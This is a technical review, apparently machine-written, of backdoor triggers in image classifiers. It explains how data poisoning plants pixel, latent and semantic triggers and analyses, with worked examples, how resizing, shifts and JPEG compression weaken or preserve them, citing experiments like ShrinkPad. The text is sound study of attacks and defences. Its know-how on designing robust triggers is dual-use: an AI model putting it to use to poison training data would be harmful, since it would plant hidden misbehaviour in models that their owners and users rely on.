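# Backdoor triggers in image models: why pixel patterns break under image transformations, and how latent and semantic triggers compare

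## What a backdoor trigger is and where it can be defined

A backdoor in an image model is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other pictures the model works as its owner expects. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list (a digit, a type of traffic sign, a person's name). In a classifier, the planted behaviour is usually to output a wrong class chosen by the attacker. The term comes from computer security, where a backdoor is hidden code that admits anyone with the right password. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to face recognition, where a pair of glasses could be the trigger and the system would identify anyone wearing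 them as the same authorised person.

Images are usually changed before they reach a classifier. Cameras compress them, websites resize them, and software crops or pads them to the size the network accepts. Any of these steps can alter a trigger, and some triggers stop working as a result.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted their first backdoor in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy (or, in a second version, a small pattern of pixels) and gave the copies a false label. They then trained a standard network on the clean images and these poisoned copies together.

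Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels. When a picture of a 1 is labeled 5, the bright corner is the only feature that reliably goes with the false label, so the network comes to depend on it. Gu and colleagues had checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, which ruled out accidental activation. They tested all 90 pairs of true and false digits. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so an owner who tested the network only on clean images would have found nothing wrong. On triggered images, the network failed to output the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

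Gu and colleagues' second case was a detector of US traffic signs. The trigger was a picture of a sticker, about the size of a Post-it note, which they pasted digitally onto signs in the training photographs. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on clean images stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a normal network. They then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

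One photograph is weak evidence, but the result is less surprising given how the network was trained. Gu and colleagues scaled the sticker in proportion to each sign, so the training images showed it at many sizes, whereas the digit trigger always covered the same pixels. They found filters in the first layer of the digit networks that responded specifically to the trigger, but in the traffic-sign networks they found only groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that did so. They attributed the lack of such filters partly to the varying scale and angle of the signs.

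### The stamping formula

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, write the step that puts a pixel trigger onto an image as

x' = (1 − α) ⊗ x + α ⊗ t

Here x is the clean image, t is the trigger pattern and x' is the triggered image. The symbol α stands for a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel value, and ⊗ means multiplication position by position. For a patch, α is 1 under the patch and 0 everywhere else. For a faint blend, α is about 0.2 wherever the pattern lies. If a pixel has brightness 100, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the trigger pixel is white (255), the patch replaces 100 with 255. The blend gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131. A blend at this strength can change a pixel by at most 51 levels.

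A trigger's visibility depends on its pattern as well as on α. When Chen and colleagues blended two patterns into photographs of faces at α = 0.2, a Hello Kitty cartoon showed up like a watermark, while random speckle was hard to notice. They also varied α at test time. In the run with the fewest poisoned images, which had the speckle blended in at 0.2, the attack worked on 97.43% of test images at 0.5, 53.74% at 0.2 and only 1.83% at 0.1. These figures suggest that a process that dims a faint pattern by half could nearly disable the trigger.

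Papers also use "blend" for different kinds of trigger. Chen and colleagues spread their blended trigger over the whole picture. Li and colleagues use the same strength of 0.2 in their experiments, but their trigger covers only a three-by-three-pixel square in the corner, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

### Three measures

Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that get the attacker's chosen class. Li and colleagues define it, for a classifier C, a stamping process S and a test image x with true class y, as

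ASR(S) = Pr[ C(S(x)) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ]

The condition after the bar excludes images that already belong to the target class. The formula in a recent survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has no such condition. On a test set with ten equal classes, a perfectly accurate model without a backdoor has a success rate of 0% with the condition and 10% without it, so small leftover success rates are hard to compare across papers. Chen and colleagues were stricter in another respect and counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85.

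Transformation robustness, again from Li and colleagues, is the success rate that remains after a transformation T:

R_T(S) = ASR(T(S))

The trigger is stamped onto the image before the transformation T is applied, and the model then classifies the result. T might be a three-pixel shift, a reduction to half size or JPEG compression at a stated quality. The resulting attack success rate (ASR) applies only to that combination of trigger, model and transformation, and a trigger that still works after compression may fail after a shift. The ASR should be reported with the model's clean accuracy under the same transformation, because a blur heavy enough to reduce the classifier to chance will lower the ASR of almost any trigger and reveals little about the one being tested.

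### Four places to define a trigger

In the stamping formula the attacker specifies the trigger as pixel values. There are at least three other places to specify it.

A trigger can be defined in the latent code of a generative model, the vector of numbers from which the model produces a picture. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, add a fixed shift t to the code w of a face generator G, so that the triggered picture is G(w + t) instead of G(w). Depending on the shift, the faces have a wider smile, a younger look or rougher skin. A wider smile is a large change in what the picture shows, but rougher skin is a change in fine texture, so a latent trigger that produces it may have more in common with a pixel pattern than its name suggests.

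The trigger can also be part of the picture's content. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) distinguishes semantic triggers from other kinds by whether the attacker has to change the input. Pixel patterns and planted physical objects produce inputs outside the ordinary set. A semantic trigger, such as a car in a rare colour, already occurs in some ordinary photographs, so the attacker doesn't need to alter them. These photographs have to be rare, because the backdoor makes the model get them wrong in its main task. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes physical objects and the joint appearance of two particular objects. The wider definition is more convenient for questions about image transformations, because resizing affects a pair of sunglasses in the same way regardless of who put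 them there.

The last place a trigger can be defined is inside the victim model, whose layers turn each picture into a series of feature vectors. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, treat a trigger as any function from images to images that changes the picture only slightly and yields the target class with high probability. On their account, many different pixel patterns lead to one region of the model's feature space. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) similarly describes a trigger's effect as shifting the features of many images in roughly the same direction in at least one layer. Both papers call these internal features "latent", so they are easy to confuse with the code that a generator turns into a picture, but the victim model computes its features from a picture that already exists.

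Labels for these spaces vary from author to author. WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, is a feature-space attack for Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, and an input-space attack for Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. The disagreement is less deep than it looks, because Wang and colleagues supply a formula that covers most cases:

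x' = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) ⊗ φ(x) + m ⊗ t )

The function φ maps the image from pixels into another space, the mask m plays the role that α did before, and φ⁻¹ maps the result back to pixels. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this reduces to the stamping formula. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) restates this view of triggers as substitutions in some input space. The formula fits latent triggers only loosely because it requires φ⁻¹ to undo φ exactly, and the encoders of image generators lose detail. Han and colleagues also draw codes at random instead of starting with a photograph.

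Every trigger reaches the classifier as pixels, whichever space it is defined in, so resizing and compression act on the pixels of every trigger, including one defined as a latent vector. The choice of space determines what stays constant from one image to the next. A patch keeps the same pixel values. A latent trigger keeps the same shift in the latent code, but the pixels that change depend on the face. Adding a smile, for example, moves different edges on a round face than on a narrow one. A semantic trigger keeps only a description constant, such as "wears sunglasses", and a trigger defined by the victim model's features keeps only the model's internal response constant. A network that learns from such varied examples cannot rely on any single pixel, which is the main reason to expect latent and semantic triggers to tolerate transformations. This argument is plausible but needs testing,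 because the network may still rely on a fine detail that all the examples share.

### "Latent backdoor" is a different idea

The similar phrase "latent backdoor" has an older, unrelated meaning. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) used it for a backdoor that stays inactive in a public "teacher" model. Companies often retrain the last few layers of such a model for their own task, which is called transfer learning and produces a "student" model. This retraining can weaken an ordinary backdoor. Yao and colleagues tied theirs to the internal features of a class that the teacher does not yet list, and it became active once a student model added that class.

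The trigger in that work is a small square of pixels in the corner of the image, so a latent backdoor can have a pixel trigger. A latent trigger can also activate a backdoor that was never dormant. Abad and colleagues also use "latent backdoor" for the vulnerable region that remains in a model's feature space after a defence has disabled the original trigger.

### Transformations before training and at test time

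At test time, a transformation can change a trigger so much that it no longer activates the backdoor, though the backdoor remains in the weights. Li and colleagues proposed transforming test images as a defence after finding that moving a small patch by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. If a transformation removes the trigger from the poisoned images before training, no consistent feature accompanies the false label, so the network doesn't learn a backdoor. R_T measures only activation in a model that has already learned the backdoor.

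There is less evidence on learning. The closest comes from *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), which studies image generators that pass on a backdoor through the training images they supply. It reports that the encoder that compresses images for the generator smooths away fine detail, which weakens pixel triggers before the generator learns from them.

However, transforming images before training does not always help the defender. If the trigger survives in altered form, the network can learn that form. An owner who resizes every picture to the same dimensions, in both training and use, alters the trigger the same way both times, so it still matches what the network learned. Random changes can even strengthen the backdoor, because the network trains on the trigger in many positions and sizes. When Li and colleagues randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training, the backdoors kept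 working under those transformations. In their basic experiments, they had randomly cropped the images before stamping them, so the trigger occupied the same pixels in every poisoned image. Some of the fragility they measured may therefore come from this way of training rather than from pixel triggers themselves.

### The two claims

The first claim is that pixel triggers are fragile, meaning that ordinary resizing, shifting or compression brings R_T far below the original ASR while clean accuracy holds up. Abad and colleagues instead assume in their theory that a trigger survives most small disturbances. They reason that any backdoor meant for realistic use would have to withstand compression and resizing.

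The second claim is that latent and semantic triggers are less fragile. Han and colleagues call the features that their triggers introduce "more natural and robust", but by robust they mean resistant to backdoor defences in general, including image transformations. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, also argue for moving the trigger from pixels to latent space, in their case that of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but for a different reason. They study poisoned images that keep their correct labels. Such an attack works best when the trigger makes the image hard to recognise, because the network then has to rely on the trigger. On one dataset, a clean model's average confidence in the true class after stamping was 0.33 for natural images and 0.45 for generated ones, and the latent trigger lowered the figure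 for generated images to 0.38. This result concerns how well networks learn a trigger from generated images, and does not directly show whether the trigger survives resizing or compression.

A fair test of the second claim would apply the same transformations to pixel, latent and semantic triggers that start with similar ASR on the same data. The pixel trigger would also have to vary during training about as much as the other two naturally do.

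## Theory: what resizing, shifting and compression do to a pixel pattern

To disable a pixel trigger, a transformation must change the pattern, and the network must have learned only the version shown in its training images. According to *Poison Ink* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), most earlier attacks are fragile because training ties one fixed pattern to the target label, and the network no longer recognises that pattern once a transformation alters it along with the rest of the picture. A network trained on the trigger at many sizes can therefore tolerate shrinking, and even a network trained on only one version can still respond if the transformation leaves that version nearly intact.

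Li and colleagues distinguish changes in a trigger's location from changes in its appearance. They draw the smallest box that encloses the trigger. The location is the position of the box's bottom right pixel, and the appearance is the arrangement of pixel values inside the box. Shifting an image by whole pixels changes only the location, while resizing usually changes both.

### Shrinking a corner patch

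Suppose a 32×32 pixel image has a white 3×3 patch in its bottom right corner, filling rows and columns 29 to 31 (counting from 0). ShrinkPad, a defence proposed by Li and colleagues, shrinks the image to 28×28 pixels and then adds black borders to bring it back to 32×32, choosing at random how much border goes on each side.

The usual way to shrink is bilinear interpolation. For each pixel of the small image, the software finds the matching point in the large one and averages the pixels around that point, giving the nearer ones more weight. ONNX's *Resize* specification, part of an open format for exchanging neural networks, locates the point by default with

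x_original = (x_resized + 0.5) / scale − 0.5

The formula adds and then subtracts 0.5 because it measures from the centre of each pixel. Here the scale is 28/32, or 0.875. Column 25 of the small image corresponds to 25.5/0.875 − 0.5 = 28.643 in the large one, so it takes 64.3% of its value from column 29 and the rest from column 28. The last three columns come out as follows.

| Column after shrinking | Matching point in the original | Mixture |
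|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28.643 | 0.357 × column 28 + 0.643 × column 29 |
| 26 | 29.786 | 0.214 × column 29 + 0.786 × column 30 |
| 27 | 30.929 | 0.071 × column 30 + 0.929 × column 31 |

Column 28 is background, so a plain white patch fades only along its inner edges. On a background of brightness 100, four of its nine pixels stay at 255, four fall to 200 and the inner corner falls to 164. A patch with detail inside it loses more. For example, columns with values 128, 0 and 128 become about 118, 27 and 119, and the contrast between them drops from 128 to 91.

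The exact weights depend on the software. Under another convention in the ONNX specification, which lines up the corner pixels of the two images, column 27 is an exact copy of column 31. Some libraries also widen the averaging window when they shrink an image, which is called antialiasing. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) found that the Python library PIL did this but the PyTorch and TensorFlow settings it examined did not. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a speed comparison of image-loading software, still turns antialiasing off in some of its resizing tests.

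Antialiasing would make little difference in this example, changing the mixture in column 25 only from 0.357/0.643 to 0.389/0.611. It matters more when the image shrinks further. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) explains that plain bilinear resizing builds each output pixel from only four source pixels, however many it replaces. If an image shrinks from 32 pixels to 8, the last output column averages columns 29 and 30 and ignores column 31, so a trigger made of only the corner pixel disappears. With antialiasing, that pixel would keep a weight of about 3% in the output.

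### Displacement does more than blur

After shrinking, the 28-pixel image can sit at five horizontal and five vertical positions inside the 32-pixel frame, 25 in all. Only one of them puts the patch back in its original corner. In 16 of the 25, the patch covers none of its nine original pixels, and black border fills them instead.

To compare the two effects, suppose a crude detector adds up how much of the patch remains at the nine original pixels. If the shrunken patch returns to its corner, the total is 78% of the original signal. Averaged over all 25 positions, it is 14%. For a detector with fixed pixel positions, displacement therefore reduces the signal far more than blur does. The drop that Li and colleagues measured after shifts of two or three pixels is consistent with this, although a real network does more than sum nine pixels.

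Averaging matters more for a faint pattern that covers the whole image. Suppose the trigger is a checkerboard that makes alternate pixels 4 levels brighter and 4 levels darker. Bilinear interpolation averages neighbours with opposite signs, so they partly cancel. In the 32-to-28 reduction, every seventh output column takes equal parts of two source columns, so the checkerboard vanishes there. Over the whole image, its average strength falls from 4 levels to just under 1. Moving the pattern back into place would not restore it, because the averaging alone removes most of it.

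### What JPEG does to a faint pattern

JPEG compression treats fine patterns in a similar way, but through rounding. CCITT's *Rec. T.81* (1992), the JPEG standard, divides an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, starting from the top left corner. The encoder subtracts 128 from each brightness value and describes the block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat one to one that changes sign at every pixel. The strength, or coefficient, of the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

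S(v,u) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ s(y,x) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

where s(y,x) is the shifted brightness at row y and column x, the sum runs over all 64 pixels, and C is 1/√2 for frequency 0 and 1 for every other frequency. The encoder then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number. The decoder multiplies by the same step. A coefficient smaller than half its step therefore comes back as zero.

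*jcparam.c* (Lane, 1998), a source file in the Independent JPEG Group's widely used encoder, lists the standard steps for brightness, which apply unchanged at quality 50. The step is 16 for the flat pattern and 99 for the pattern with the highest frequency in both directions.

On a flat grey block of brightness 128, the ±4 checkerboard produces a coefficient of about 26 at the top frequency. That is about 0.27 of the step of 99, so it rounds to zero. The checkerboard also contributes to 15 other coefficients, each at most about a tenth of its step, so these round to zero as well and the block comes back flat grey. A trigger that makes every pixel 4 levels brighter changes each pixel by the same amount, but at zero frequency. Its flat coefficient is 32, exactly two steps of 16, so the change survives in full.

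A higher quality setting uses smaller steps. At 75, the default in Lane's file, the steps are half as large, so the step for the highest frequency is 50. The ratio 26/50 is about 0.53, which rounds up to one whole step. The checkerboard survives, but the decoder restores a coefficient of 50 instead of 26 and drops the 15 smaller coefficients. The resulting pattern swings by about 12 levels in the middle of the block and by less than half a level at its corners. Compression has made the trigger stronger and changed its shape, and whether the backdoor still responds depends on the network.

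A pattern therefore survives compression only if its strength passes a threshold. At quality 75, a checkerboard on flat grey disappears at ±3 but survives at ±4. At quality 50, the faintest whole-number checkerboard that survives is ±8. Small differences in strength or quality can decide whether a trigger works, so a test at one quality setting is weak evidence about another. Another encoder may also use different steps at "quality 50". ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993), an annex to the standard, gives the table only as an example, derived from experiments on what viewers notice.

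In a photograph, unlike a flat grey block, the picture's own detail adds to the same coefficients as the trigger. If that detail contributes 40 at the top frequency, the coefficient rounds to zero without the trigger, but the trigger raises it to 66, which rounds up to a full step of 99. If the detail contributes 60, the coefficient rounds to 99 with or without the trigger. A faint trigger can thus survive in only some blocks of a picture. In smooth areas such as sky or skin, where the top coefficients are close to zero, the flat-grey result is a good guide.

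Colour patterns also lose detail because Lane's encoder, by default, stores colour at half resolution in each direction. If it does this by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels, a colour pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel cancels out before the rounding begins.

### The frequency argument and its limits

These examples support the general argument that triggers made of fine detail should be fragile, because compression and blurring remove fine detail first. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, apply this argument to invisible triggers. Attackers hide these triggers in high frequencies because people rarely notice changes there, but encoders discard the same frequencies for the same reason. Li, Chen and Chen found that compression lowers attack success. However, they compressed the poisoned images before training, so this result doesn't separate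 the effect on learning the backdoor from the effect on activating it. They tested activation more directly by filtering high frequencies out of the triggered test images, which also lowered the attack success rate.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite design lesson in *LADDER* and place their trigger at low frequencies. They measure robustness by the trigger's distance from the zero-frequency corner of the wave-pattern grid, with a smaller distance counting as more robust. This is a reasonable but inexact approximation for JPEG, because the steps in the standard table don't always increase with distance. The flat pattern has a step of 16, but the smallest step, 10, is two places away from it, and the largest, 121, is slightly short of the top frequency. The distance measure also ignores the trigger's strength, which decided the outcome for the checkerboard at quality 75.

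A pattern can survive these transformations and still be a poor trigger. A photograph that is 4 levels brighter looks like the same scene in slightly better light, and the clean training images already contain such differences under their correct labels. The network would therefore be unlikely to associate the brightness with the target class. A low-frequency trigger has to be distinct enough from the large, smooth variations in ordinary pictures for the network to learn it.

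*Poison Ink* is a counterexample to a rule based on frequency alone. Zhang and colleagues hide colour information along the edges of objects. Edges are high-frequency features, yet the trigger is designed to withstand cropping, resizing, flipping and rotation. Zhang and colleagues reason that an edge remains an edge under these changes and moves with its object. They also randomly transform images while training the network that embeds the trigger, so the design does not isolate the effect of edges. Still, the example shows that a trigger's relation to the rest of the picture matters as well as its frequency.

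Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that other triggers are fragile because they are unrelated to the picture they cover. That seems too strong, because a constant pattern can still appear in many versions, as Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign sticker did when its size varied during training.

### Why convolution does not make position irrelevant

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position. If the input moves by one pixel, the filters' responses also move by one pixel. If the network then keeps only the average or maximum response of each filter over the whole image, its output should not depend on where a pattern appears. So it is not obvious why a network that recognises a patch in one corner would miss it three pixels away.

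One reason is that images have borders. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) reports that a network with a single convolutional layer followed by a global maximum perfectly classified the position of a patch that appeared at different places in an image. To see how this is possible, suppose a filter three pixels wide moves along a row of five pixels and responds only to the left-hand pixel it covers. A bright pixel at the left end of the row produces a response one place to the right. A bright pixel at the right end would produce its response beyond the end of the row, where the network computes nothing. The maximum response is therefore high when the bright pixel is at the left end and zero when it is at the right end.

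The paper also shows that border effects can reach far into the image when filters are large. Units in the later layers of a deep network draw on a wide area of the input, so border information can reach the middle too. A trigger in the corner touches two borders from the start, which makes its position especially easy to learn.

Striding also makes networks sensitive to shifts. To save computation, many networks evaluate some filters only at every second position. Suppose such a filter has the weights 1, 2 and 1 and the network evaluates it at even positions. A bright pixel at position 4 produces one response of 2, but shifting it to position 5 produces two responses of 1. Later layers can amplify this difference. A shift of two pixels would only move the original response to the next evaluated position.

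The last layers can depend on position directly. Some networks turn the final grid of features into one long list and give each entry its own weight, so the same feature counts differently at the left and at the right. Others first average each feature over the grid, which discards where the feature occurred. But if an earlier layer has learned a feature that detects a patch next to the bottom border, the average preserves that information.

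So a convolutional network can depend on a trigger's position, but training determines whether it does. When every poisoned image has the patch in the same corner, a detector that works only in that corner fits the training data as well as one that works everywhere. Clean images may even favour the corner-only detector, because small bright squares elsewhere in a picture, such as windows or reflections, come with correct labels. If the patch appears at many positions during training, the corner-only detector makes errors and the network has to learn a more general one.

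Li and colleagues' version of such training averages the error over a range of transformations up to a chosen maximum size. This trains the network to respond to the trigger within that range, but gives no reason to expect a response beyond it.

### How a trigger can be both small and robust

A more abstract argument seems to show that no small trigger could survive disturbance. Abad and colleagues limit a trigger to a change of at most a small distance ε₁, and assume that both triggered and clean images keep their predicted class under most disturbances of size up to ε. These conditions appear to conflict if ε₁ is no larger than ε. Adding the trigger to a clean image is then a disturbance within ε that changes the prediction, and subtracting it restores the clean image and its correct prediction.

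Abad and colleagues answer that the assumption covers only most small disturbances, so a few directions can undo the trigger as long as they are rare. They write that this "would be impossible to achieve in a low-dimensional space" but is not exceptional in a high-dimensional one. They do not derive the claim, but a short calculation makes it plausible.

Suppose a disturbance has the same overall size as the trigger and a random direction. In two dimensions, it would have a one-in-three chance of cancelling at least half of the trigger. A 32×32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,072 dimensions, so a random disturbance typically cancels or adds about 2% of the trigger, and the chance that it cancels at least half is less than one in 10¹⁹⁰. A small trigger can therefore be nearly immune to random noise of its own size, provided that the network tolerates the noise's other changes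 to the image.

In the example at quality 50, JPEG turns the checkerboard block back into flat grey, so the change it makes is exactly the trigger with its sign reversed. The calculation treats this change as practically impossible because it assumes a random direction, but compression does not act in a random direction. JPEG removes faint, fine patterns in general, including this trigger, so it can cancel the trigger without any information about it.

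The argument also doesn't cover shifts, because they are not small. Moving a white 3×3 patch by three pixels changes 18 pixels, the nine it leaves and the nine it enters, so the change is about 1.4 times as large as the trigger in Euclidean distance. Moving the rest of the picture adds much more. Abad and colleagues deliberately leave the distance unspecified, since a disturbance that is small by one measure can be large by another. Whether a white patch is a smaller trigger than a faint blend also depends on the measure, because the patch changes a few pixels by a lot and the blend changes every pixel by a little.

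The high-dimensional answer therefore resolves the contradiction but does not show that any particular trigger is robust. If many pixel patterns lead to one region of the network's feature space, as Abad and colleagues hold, a transformed trigger may still activate the backdoor even though it no longer resembles the original, but this has to be measured for each trigger.

### What the theory predicts

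A pattern's frequency affects how well it withstands shifts as well as compression. When a repeating wave moves by d pixels, its correlation with the original is cos(2πd/P), where P is the length of one cycle in pixels. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and −1 means that light and dark have swapped places. A wave with one cycle every 32 pixels has a correlation of 0.83 after a three-pixel shift. The checkerboard reverses after a shift of one or three pixels but matches itself again after two. The table compares three triggers on a flat background.

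| Trigger | JPEG at quality 50 | Shift of three pixels |
|---|---|---|
| White 3×3 patch, always in the same corner | Survives with distorted edges; it changes the block's flat coefficient by almost 11 steps | Covers none of its old pixels |
| ±4 checkerboard over the whole image | Disappears | Light and dark squares change places |
| ±4 wave, one cycle per 32 pixels | Survives to within about one brightness level | Correlation of 0.83 with the original |

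The three pixel triggers each have a different set of weaknesses. The effect of a shift also depends on the patch's size. A three-pixel shift to the left moves a 3×3 patch completely off its old position, but a patch 12 pixels wide still covers three quarters of its old area. The table describes only what happens to the pattern, not how a network responds to it. A network trained on images with the patch in many places could still respond to it after the shift.

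On this account, a trigger's fragility depends on its frequency, strength, size and position, and on how much it varied during training, rather than on whether it is a pixel pattern. Experiments can test three predictions. Varying a patch's position during training should keep it working when the image is shifted, even if the patch looks the same. Among patterns of equal strength, smooth ones should survive compression better than finely detailed ones. If a latent trigger's only consistent effect is a fine skin texture, JPEG compression should weaken it much as it weakens a faint checkerboard.

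## Controlled experiments that change the trigger or the image

Li and colleagues tested changes to a trigger's location and appearance separately before they transformed whole images. They trained two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. A quarter of the training images had the attacker's label and a 3×3 patch of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner.

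Stamping this patch two or three pixels (less than a tenth of the image's width) out of place at test time caused the drop in attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to below 50% mentioned earlier. Only the patch moved, so damage to the rest of the image cannot explain the drop.

They then kept the patch in its corner and changed the brightness of its grey pixels, which was 128 during training. Lower values reduced the ASR sharply, while higher values had no effect. A simple filter would behave this way if it subtracted the patch's black pixels from its grey ones and activated the backdoor when the difference exceeded a threshold of, say, 100. The original patch gives a difference of 128. Darkening the grey pixels to 64 takes the difference below the threshold, but brightening them to 255 takes it further above. Any threshold below 128 gives the same pattern.

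Other experiments also found that weakening a trigger harms the attack more than strengthening it does. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) trained networks on a faint patch that changed each pixel by only 16 levels, then tested them with the patch at full strength. Whenever the faint patch had worked on more than 20% of test images, the full-strength patch worked on nearly all of them. *A4O* (2025) gradually weakened three kinds of trigger, including a blended pattern and WaNet's warping. The ASR declined, then collapsed once the trigger became very weak.

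### Flipping and shrinking the whole image

A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot move or darken just the trigger, but can transform every incoming picture. Li and colleagues tested a left-right flip and ShrinkPad, which shrank the picture by one to four pixels. For these tests they made the patch's light pixels white. They also tested the attack from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, which stamps a symmetrical trigger in all four corners. The table gives the ASR in percent and the share of ShrinkPad positions that put the bottom right patch back in its corner.

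| Test-time change | Positions restoring the corner | One corner, VGG-19 | One corner, ResNet-34 | Four corners, VGG-19 | Four corners, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 100 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| Flip | – | 1.1 | 0.8 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Shrink by 1 pixel | 1 in 4 | 91.8 | 58.1 | 93.2 | 64.0 |
| Shrink by 2 | 1 in 9 | 22.7 | 14.9 | 67.1 | 24.2 |
| Shrink by 3 | 1 in 16 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 19.8 | 11.1 |
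| Shrink by 4 | 1 in 25 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

The flip is especially informative because it preserves every pixel value and lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. It moves the single patch to the opposite corner, where the patch no longer activates the backdoor. The four-corner trigger looks the same after a flip, so it still works.

Shrinking the images by four pixels lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 to 4.3 points, depending on the network and the attack. This loss is noticeable, but far too small to explain a fall in ASR from 100% to under 2%.

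The shrinking results also suggest that blur from interpolation mattered as well as displacement. If all positions are equally likely, the patch should return to its corner on 25% of images after shrinking by one pixel and on 4% after shrinking by four. After shrinking by one pixel, the ASR was well above 25%, so the backdoor often worked with the patch one pixel out of place. After shrinking by four, the ASR was only about 1.5%, and even that may consist mostly of ordinary mistakes. ResNet-34 misclassified 8.6% of clean images under this transformation, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 1% of images would land in the target class anyway. So the backdoor probably failed on most of the images where the patch did return to its corner.

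Changes that leave the trigger in place weakened the attacks much less. Li and colleagues added random noise to ResNet-34's test images, and at the strongest setting clean accuracy fell to 36.4% while the corner patch still worked every time. This fits the earlier calculation that random noise is very unlikely to cancel a particular pattern. Random changes of up to 40% in hue, contrast, brightness or saturation also left the corner patch's success rate at 100%, and no attack's success rate fell below 92%. Unlike resizing, uniform darkening keeps a patch's pattern and position.

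Flipping and ShrinkPad need no training, so they take little computation as defences. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger and then repairs the network, reduced the ASR about as far but took roughly 30,000 seconds on VGG-19 and 80,000 on ResNet-34. Li and colleagues proposed their defence as a baseline for comparison and did not claim that it was better or harder to evade than others.

They also drew saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel influences a network's output. On images with an intact trigger, the maps concentrated on the patch. After ShrinkPad, they followed the outline of the pictured object, as expected if the network had gone back to classifying the object. The maps come from a handful of example images, and they show which pixels affect the output but not how the network computes it. They support the success rates but add little independent evidence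 about the mechanism.

### Changing the trigger before inserting it

*Trembling triggers* (Pasquini and Böhme, 2020) studied a face recognition network that assigns photographs to 2,622 identities. Another research group had already planted the backdoor, using a square trigger computed from the network. Pasquini and Böhme transformed only this square, then blended it into photographs. With the untransformed square, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.89.

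The order of the steps differs from the one in ShrinkPad. With C for the classifier, S for stamping, T for the transformation and t for the trigger, the two tests are

Whole image: C( T( S(x; t) ) )

Trigger alone: C( S( x; T(t) ) )

Transformation robustness, as defined earlier, refers to transformations of the whole image. Altering the trigger alone keeps the face intact, so a fall in ASR must come from the change to the trigger or to how it fits the picture. When a website resizes a photograph, the face shrinks too, which may make the correct identity harder to recognise and weaken the facial evidence that competes with the trigger. Similarly, shifting only the trigger may move it off the person's chin, whereas shifting the whole photograph keeps it on the chin and changes its distance from the border.

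For most transformations, the ASR fell steadily as the change grew stronger. Shrinking the square lowered the ASR much more than enlarging it, even though its centre didn't move. Sharpening had almost no effect. Higher contrast and greater opacity raised the ASR, consistent with the results for patch brightness.

Covering the inner or upper left part of the square weakened the trigger more than removing the same number of pixels at random, while covering the lower right part weakened it no more than random removal. Pasquini and Böhme suggested that the upper left part may matter because of the image content it hides.

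To study that interaction, they sorted the photographs by how much of the face the square overlapped. The attack worked best when there was no overlap. However, those photographs tended to have small faces, which the network without a backdoor also recognised less often, so the higher attack success rate does not prove that a trigger clear of the face is easier to detect.

Ordinary errors affect the other figures as well. The backdoored network identified 75% of clean photographs correctly. Across the transformations, its accuracy and ASR added up to almost 1, so nearly every misidentified face was assigned to the target identity. A trigger with no effect would therefore still have an ASR of about 0.25. Measured from that baseline, a fall from 0.89 to 0.5 removes about 61% of the trigger's effect, rather than the 44% obtained by measuring from zero. The problem was worse in a second network,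 which estimated age. Its ASR started below 85% but never fell under 40%, even when the trigger was completely covered.

### The eight-pixel peaks and JPEG

When Pasquini and Böhme shifted the square, the ASR fell unevenly, with small peaks at multiples of eight pixels. They suggested a link to JPEG's eight-pixel blocks, because their procedure saved each triggered image as a JPEG at quality 75.

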